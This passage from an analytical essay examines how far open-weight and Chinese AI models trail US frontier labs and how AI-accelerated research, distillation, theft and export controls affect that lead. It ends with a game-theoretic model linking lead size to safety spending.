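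Whether the test questions are public makes a larger difference. The analysis that found DeepSeek's R1 to be 4.3 months behind o1-preview covered 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. In 2026 the open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

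The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests. Test questions and answers can end up in the training data, and developers can also train a model on tasks much like those in a benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues consider easy. Developers of closed models can do this too, but the results suggest they do it less or gain less from it.

The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On those DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI measured a gap of eight months. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, which are public. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the non-public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2,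 a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 63%.

Tuning may not explain all of the six-month difference, since companies prefer to publish the tests on which their models do well. CAISI, by contrast, committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. The results for Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, are more mixed. Across the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may even outscore Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to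 Anthropic's better tools and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

Private tests can also exaggerate a lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores without anyone noticing. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, may also have helped its own models. Neither problem explains CAISI's result for V4 Pro, because CAISI ran the model itself, checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, and did not use FrontierMath. The eight-month figure is therefore more credible than the two-month one.

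The measured gap also depends on the period a benchmark comes from. yaroslavvb's index uses today's hard tests, on which all models from 2023 score close to the bottom, so it cannot rank them reliably or give a meaningful lag for that year. Cloutier and colleagues avoid this by dividing the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and giving each era its own tests. They measure how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of the era. For reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to an updated R1 in May 2025. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

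Even this careful approach depends on what counts as a match. By Raschka's count, the original R1 matched the closed models from 130 days (4.3 months) earlier, which agrees with the 17-benchmark analysis. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 was still 12 points short, so they counted another four months before a match.

They conclude that the time to catch up halves with every era and call the pattern remarkably consistent. That description is too strong, because three eras are very few to base a trend on and the figures only partly fit. Half of 8.5 months is a little over four, so 4.8 months fits reasonably well but six does not.

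Other evidence leaves it unclear whether open-weight models are gaining on closed ones. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months and described it as narrower than two years before. In the 17-benchmark analysis, however, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests.

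### Models that outsiders cannot test

Most of these figures compare release dates, but companies can keep a finished model in-house for as long as the gaps themselves. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 over seven months (218 days) after it finished training the model. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5.

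Adding this time can change a lag considerably. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Ergo's weights were released. Counting from the assumed end of Mythos's training, it was 175 + 114 = 289 days behind, or nine and a half months, minus any time Amazon had Ergo before releasing it. Epoch AI thinks its own four-month estimate may be too low, partly because the leader never releases some models.

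Release dates may understate the leader's advantage by less now than they did in 2023, since Mythos's 114 days are about half of GPT-4's 218. But these are only two models, which may not be typical, and one of the figures is a guess.

### Why none of these figures is a catch-up time

All the lags above are historical, but a leader that wants to know how long it could pause needs the catch-up time. The two can be compared for June 2026. GLM-5.2 had a lag of 3.4 months on yaroslavvb's index, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was a week old. On the index Raschka used, an open-weight model had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no other had done so earlier, the catch-up time in mid-June was 4.6 months, and using the lag as a forecast would have underestimated it by more than a month.

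The gap may be larger in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading models used an average of 20 of these flaws to run any code they liked on the target, which is the most serious kind of attack such a flaw allows. Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

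The two institutes call these results preliminary and do not convert them into a lag in months. Such a lag would not show how long an open-weight model will take to get from none of the 41 to 20. AISI had similarly warned that GLM-5.2's lag of 4 to 7 months is "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

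## How a lead changes when AI speeds up AI research

Catch-up times are hard to forecast partly because developers are speeding up as AI takes over parts of the research. A general speed-up can leave a lead of several months unchanged or shrink it to a few weeks. The outcome depends largely on how much progress the leader makes alone and how much comes from discoveries its rivals can also use.

### The hoarded-ideas model

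The AI researcher Paul Christiano said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. People who cited him often added that no single project could pull far ahead, because it would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's predicted speed but argued that one project could still pull far ahead.

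His argument used a toy model in which several projects discover ideas and either publish them for everyone to use or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard plus everything public. If there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and ten rivals have hoarded 50 each, then the rivals have 500 private ideas between them. But each rival can use only 1,050 ideas in total, so the leader, with 1,100, is ahead without having out-innovated the others combined.

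Projects with more ideas discover new ones faster, so the leader's private stock of ideas grows faster than its rivals' stocks do. Kokotajlo concluded that the lead would tend to grow. He imagined the top companies keeping their discoveries secret for about five years while relying on money from investors, parent companies or governments.

In 2021, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew the original argument, which had shown that the lead grows when counted in ideas but then treated it as a lead in years. If everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. Many readers had attacked this step, but according to the review, none had identified the actual mistake.

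### A fixed delay and a fixed hoard

Suppose every project hoards everything, and a project's speed depends only on how many ideas it has. When the follower reaches some number of ideas, it moves exactly as fast as the leader did at that point. It therefore follows the leader's path after a fixed delay *T*. If the leader's capability at time *t* is *C*(*t*), the follower's is *C*(*t* − *T*), and

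capability gap = *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *T*) = *T* × the leader's average rate of progress over the last *T*.

If a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, faster progress widens the gap between them. For example, if the leader's stock of ideas doubles every year and the follower is one year behind, the follower has 50 ideas when the leader has 100. Two years later, the follower has 200 and the leader has 400. The gap has grown from 50 ideas to 200, but the follower's historical lag and catch-up time are both still one year.

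Now suppose instead that the leader has a private stock of *H* ideas that never grows. All new progress comes from shared discoveries, which reach both developers at once at a rate of *r* a year. The follower will have as many ideas as the leader has today once another *H* shared ideas have come in, so

lead = *H* / *r*.

If the leader has 100 private ideas and there are 50 new shared ideas a year, its lead is two years. If AI raises the shared rate to 500 a year, the lead drops to 0.2 years, or 2.4 months, even though the leader still has all 100 private ideas. It would need 1,000 private ideas to stay two years ahead.

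| Ideas per year | Fixed two-year delay: lead in ideas | Fixed two-year delay: lead in time | Fixed hoard: lead in ideas | Fixed hoard: lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 2 years | 100 | 2 years |
| 100 | 200 | 2 years | 100 | 1 year |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2 years | 100 | 2.4 months |

(The figures for the fixed delay assume that the pace has held for at least two years.)

Kokotajlo's example lies between these extremes. The leader makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public research, which speeds up both developers equally. The lead then grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks dramatically when measured in clock time.

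In the long run, a leader that makes a tenth of its discoveries in-house and takes the rest from the shared pool has ten ideas for every nine in the pool. If the pool doubles every year, it needs about 1.8 months to grow from nine to ten, so the leader is 1.8 months ahead. If the pool doubles every three months, the lead is two weeks. A leader that makes half of its discoveries in-house has twice as many ideas as the pool, so it is a full doubling ahead, which is a year at the slower pace and three months at the faster one.

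One reader of the review pointed out that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as research does. If an idea takes a year to leak however fast research goes, a leader that discovers ideas ten times faster has about ten times as many unleaked ideas. *H* and *r* then rise together, so the lead in months does not shrink. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was not sure it would be enough to cancel the automatic shrinking.

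*AI 2027* is closer to the hoarding case, because OpenBrain keeps its breakthroughs to itself and they help its pursuers very little. DeepCent's delay behind OpenBrain is not fixed, though, because DeepCent has fewer chips.

### What two months contain in AI 2027

In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose AI R&D progress multiplier has just risen from 10 to 25. At a constant multiplier of 10, two months would produce as much algorithmic progress as 20 months without AI assistance, and at a constant 25, as much as 50 months. If the multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over those two months by the same percentage each week, the figure would be about 33 months.

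The few weeks that the Oversight Committee argues about are equivalent to 33 months of ordinary research. DeepCent could cover that in 3.3 months because AI speeds up its research by a factor of 10. A chip shortage would make this take longer, and any further rise in the multiplier would shorten it.

The conversion covers only algorithmic progress. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute, which they do not expect AI researchers to accelerate much in so short a time. On that assumption, OpenBrain's two months are equivalent to about 17 months of overall progress at the ordinary pace, half of what the multiplier alone would suggest.

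### Compute bottlenecks

The multipliers are much lower than the speed of the AI systems that produce them. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that their first milestone, a superhuman coder, makes coding roughly 100 times faster. They expect research as a whole to go only five times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

The estimate of a fivefold speedup is the product of several guesses, rounded down from 5.8. A company with almost instant coding could use all its chips for its most urgent project for a while, which might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times. It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times), waste fewer runs on bugs (another 1.2 to 2), and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one system share the same blind spots, which might reduce the speedup by up to a fifth.

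To estimate the speed-up from the next milestone, an AI that does the whole job of the best human researchers, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers. The researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their present compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier developers, whose experiments need more compute, and to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so the net speed-up is 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They raised the estimate to 26 to account for having 30 times as many researchers, all as good as the company's best. A second survey-based method gave 24. Multiplying separate speed-ups, as they had done for the coder, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

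Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a multiplier of 25, which turns two months into as much as 50. They later acknowledged in a disclaimer that the figure depends on a few small surveys and a good deal of intuition.

If chips really are the bottleneck, a leader with more of them keeps adding months to its lead, as OpenBrain does.

### Diminishing returns

Discoveries also tend to get harder, since researchers make the easy ones first. In a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, AI improves very fast through better methods on much the same chips. This is possible only if AI labour improves faster than the problems get harder.

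Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on AI software produces *k* doublings in the value of AI research labour. Progress accelerates if *k* is above 1, because each doubling takes less time than the one before, and slows down if *k* is below 1, even with no humans involved. Kokotajlo and Lifland got a *k* of about 4 under one set of assumptions and about 2.3 under another, which they compared with the researcher Tom Davidson's 2022 estimate of 2.

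In their forecast, the two forces work against each other. They estimate that if only humans did the research, it would take 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researcher to one that is vastly better, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. But the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the first step and to 2,000 during the second, so the median times in their simulation are about four months and two months. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the steps would take nine months and almost four years.

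Their 80% range for the 95 years is 2.4 to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. Other models share the same basic ingredients. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE divide AI research into many tasks and forecast how much more capable AI must become to go from doing a fifth of them to all of them.

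Diminishing returns affect the leader first. If the leader reaches a level where progress almost stops, a follower on the same path gets there *T* months later and the capability gap closes, even though the follower stayed *T* months behind all the way up. A two-month lead therefore matters most while progress is accelerating and very little once progress has levelled off.

### Anthropic's measured speed-up

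METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

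The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI systems cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on their own. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

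Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging how long the acceleration can last. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which suggests the company believes it has a hoard, in the toy model's sense, that is worth protecting.

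Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if software and training compute normally contribute equally, each supplies one of every two units of progress. To double the total to four while compute still supplies one, software must supply three, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

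Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that software progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute), so with the same compute, doubling progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she puts the increase in labour at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Giving labour and compute equal weight is only an assumption, but other figures also show a gap between effort and results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

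Cotra's argument also means that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If Anthropic's models stopped getting better at research, the company's progress would slow again, and a lead of a given number of months would represent less progress.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who had made the most detailed forecasts, read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. They consider this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an acceleration a probability below 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their model underestimated the pace so badly over three months that it is weak support for any precise claim about how leads will change over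 the next year.

### What the speed-up does to a lead

At twice the old pace, a four-month lead for Anthropic would contain about eight months of its earlier progress. At METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, it would contain between 5 and 12 months. These speedups are well below the one *AI 2027* describes for August, when two months contain about 17 months of overall progress, but a four-month lead would already represent more progress than it did in 2024.

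The figures cover benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely these scores track broader real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The eight-month gap therefore applies to tasks with clear answers, and a follower could be closer or further behind on work that is harder to score.

METR did not measure whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up too. If a rival four months behind is speeding up in the same way four months later, it will stay four months behind while the capability gap roughly doubles. If it is still moving at Anthropic's old pace, it will need about eight months to cover what Anthropic did in the last four. If most of the acceleration comes from methods that everyone is learning, the lead in months may be shrinking.

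METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower figure combines Anthropic's models with everyone else's, so it doesn't measure any rival's pace. METR gives two possible explanations for the drop, both about measurement. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

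Released models also give little evidence of whether a developer's progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models, and METR has published no comparable series for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Chinese developers.

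## How trailing developers catch up: copying, theft, hiring and compute

A rival's speed depends partly on its own work and partly on what it gets from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the capability of Chinese models this way. Some of it comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers, purchased training environments and the use of American models as tools.

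If the United States slowed down, the gap would depend less on where trailing developers got a resource than on whether it kept helping them after the leader stopped. Smuggled chips would keep working, but a company that relies on distilling the leader's models would soon have no better model to learn from.

### Published research and people who change jobs

Methods are the easiest thing to copy. Researchers publish many of them, and outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the rest. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Seeing that something works also persuades other laboratories to put serious effort into it.

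Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for trial and error.

Hiring probably helps leading AI developers at least as much as trailing ones. Researchers who change employers take practical knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which people seldom publish. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others leave universities and poorer laboratories for richer ones. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions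 stay there.

Ideas and models also travel in both directions. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI doubts that copying and hiring could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, though it does not estimate the effect of either in months. A leader can slow the spread of its ideas and models by publishing less, and it can still read what everyone else publishes.

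### What distillation transfers

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the outputs and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation originally meant training a model to match the probabilities that a stronger model gives to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so trailing developers have to work from the text alone.

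Trailing developers can gain far more from copying text that includes a model's reasoning than from copying bare answers. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems started under 1% and reached 3% after training on questions and answers alone. With the reasoning included, it reached between 52% and 55%. On a harder test the reasoning helped much less, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%. A model this weak has a great deal to learn, so these results are little evidence of how much a company only a few months behind would gain.

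Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could let a follower get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the compute saving was several-fold on one benchmark and several orders of magnitude on another. The smallest of these models was also much less capable than R1, scoring 34% on GPQA Diamond against R1's 72%.

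Distillation also can't replace *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in capability. Its author's company, Zyphra, also distils other models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes a similar argument and adds that a badly chosen teacher model can make the student model worse.

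Copying can be fast. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs. If so, Moonshot put those outputs to use within weeks.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months this saves. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor for the Chinese laboratories, or that its effect would be easy to express as a time gap. Converting a compute saving into months requires assuming how fast the frontier is moving. For illustration, if the leader's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving is worth almost six months, but if it grows thirtyfold, the saving is worth less than four.

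### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic was naming seven Chinese laboratories and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

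These are Anthropic's own counts, and their importance varies considerably by company. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's share of the February total, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to make a noticeable difference to its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), whereas the developers of Olmo 3, an American open model, used about 20 billion at the comparable stage of training.

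The White House made broader claims in a memo of 23 April, accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and tricking models into revealing proprietary information, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo conceded that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, though they sell for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

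In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further, accusing six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much they gained. They say distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but don't say by how much.

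Some of their details cannot be right. They list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before Claude 3.7 came out, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used all three for V3.2, which it released in December 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had made available to everyone.

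None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press in February. China's foreign ministry called the White House accusation "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial scale AI theft*. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that by September China was threatening countermeasures. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects to treating the conduct of some companies as that of the whole country.

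Benchmarks can't show how much distillation contributes. Chinese models went from roughly 26 points behind on Epoch AI's index in September 2023 to about 3 points behind when R1 came out, but SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out that such scores don't separate a company's own progress from what it took from others. SCSP, a Washington think tank, is otherwise sympathetic to the distillation accusations.

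Stopping distillation altogether looks very hard. The three agencies advise companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A follower can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale says is harder to stop. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress that would publicly list offenders and authorise sanctions against them. A House committee advanced the bill in April.

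### Stolen secrets and stolen weights

The distillation accusations above are about outputs, which the companies sell, though some headlines call distillation theft or espionage. Theft in the narrower sense means taking something the leader has kept to itself.

A developer that steals an algorithmic secret, such as a training method, learns roughly what a departing researcher could have told it. The secret saves experiments, but the developer still has to train a model, which takes months and many chips. Stolen weights are a finished model, so the developer's lag immediately falls to the age of the stolen model.

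Stealing a model closes the gap only temporarily if the thief improves more slowly than the leader. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower 1, as in the earlier example, and the follower steals the leader's newest model. The two are level that day. A year later the leader has gained 24 points and the follower 12, so the follower is 12 points behind, a historical lag of six months. DeepCent loses ground this way in *AI 2027*.

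The thief also needs chips to run the model. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies, and that limit matters more as AI systems take over the research.

There is no good public estimate of how many months theft has saved any AI developer, because a careful thief would leave few traces and a company whose weights were stolen would have reasons not to announce it. A leader can prevent distillation of its internal models by keeping them off the market, but only security protects them from theft.

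### Compute and export controls

A trailing developer with enough chips can make progress without taking anything from the leader. Chips let it train larger models and run experiments to find better methods. Most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, so a shortage of chips also slows that search. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring larger gains as training compute grows, so they widen the advantage of whoever has more compute.

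The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose own chipmakers are behind, to limit Chinese developers' compute. Chinese companies can partly get around these export controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad through the cloud. Distillation is another way around the controls, which therefore give Chinese companies a further reason to distil. Interconnects calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because the follower in effect pays for the leader's chips to produce its training data, and adds that a banned account is much easier to obtain than tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

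Current shares of compute are hard to establish. Epoch AI says it doesn't have enough data on companies' total budgets, beyond comparisons such as the tenfold one between Anthropic and two Chinese developers in 2025. It does estimate the compute that went into individual models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
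| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

If these estimates are right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute. Reaching the leader's old level takes far less compute than reaching its current one. Methods improve for everyone, and OpenAI could presumably also have built a GPT-5 with less compute by January, so the estimates don't mean Moonshot is eleven times more efficient than OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* finds no strong evidence that the Chinese developers use compute more efficiently.

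Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has not changed much, and that this explains why the capability gap hasn't either. It thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and a shortage of domestic chips hold Chinese companies back. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Chinese chip production could catch up in the longer term.

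### If the leader stops or withholds its models

Copying gets less productive as the follower draws closer, because there is less left to copy. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month. The follower gains 1 from its own research and compute, and copying also closes an eighth of the remaining gap each month. With a gap of *g* points,

follower's speed = 1 + *g*/8 points a month.

When the gap is 8 points, the follower gains 2 points a month, as the leader does, so the gap stays at 8 points and the historical lag stays at four months. The numbers are invented, but they show how a follower that would progress only half as fast as the leader on its own can stay the same distance behind for years.

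If the leader stops, the follower slows down too. It gains 2 points a month at first and 1 point a month by the time it draws level, after about five and a half months (8 × ln 2). If the leader had kept going, the follower would have had more to copy and would have gained the same 8 points in four months. Without copying, it would have needed eight months.

If the leader keeps advancing but releases nothing new, the follower still reaches the last public model after five and a half months. By then the leader's internal model is 11 points ahead, and the gap grows by a point a month from then on unless the follower has another way to learn what the leader is doing.

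| Channel | If the leader stops advancing | If it advances but keeps new models in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Helps until the follower nears the leader's last model | Helps only up to the last public model |
| Imitating methods | Old methods remain, but no new ones appear | Harder, because outsiders see less |
| Hiring and theft | Bring only what the leader already has | Can still reach the internal work |
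| Own research and compute | Continue as before | Continue as before |

A model distilled from the leader's can surpass it. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation within the company. But a follower needs its own discoveries and chips to get much beyond the leader's level.

Companies earn their money by selling access to their models, so withholding them would reduce revenue. Interconnects does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling access soon. A company could instead reserve its best model for selected customers, and Interconnected reports that many people predict such limited releases will end large-scale distillation.

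祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), argues that American companies are already trying to limit the spread of their capabilities, which would force trailing developers to rely more on their own data, chips and methods. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks twelfth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But it ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests to the index in late October. Much of the apparent fall therefore comes from the new tests, and it is too early to attribute it to anything the American companies have withheld.

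## How the size of the gap affects spending on safety

The size of a lead affects how much speed a developer will give up for safety. Testing a model for longer, or training it so that people can monitor it more easily, takes time and sometimes reduces capability. A developer with a rival close behind can spare less of either. In the best-known formal model of this trade-off, the danger comes from a leader with a narrow lead. In some later ones, it comes from a follower that is some way behind and has little to lose.

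### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

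A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the top team is Δ ahead of the second. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the second team's average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would then be its average payoff. It has no reason to do this as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives

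leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and could get no more than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking. If the lead doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If enmity then doubles to 1, safety falls back to 0.4.

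The lead, Δ, is the number of months a developer is ahead divided by the number of months that complete safety would delay it, so a lead of 1 is just enough to cover the delay. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is two months ahead and its safety detour takes about three, so Δ is roughly 0.67. By this formula, OpenBrain would take full precautions only if it thought a safe Chinese victory was at most two-thirds as bad as a disaster.

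### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how large the lead will be. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas to teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
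|---|---|---|
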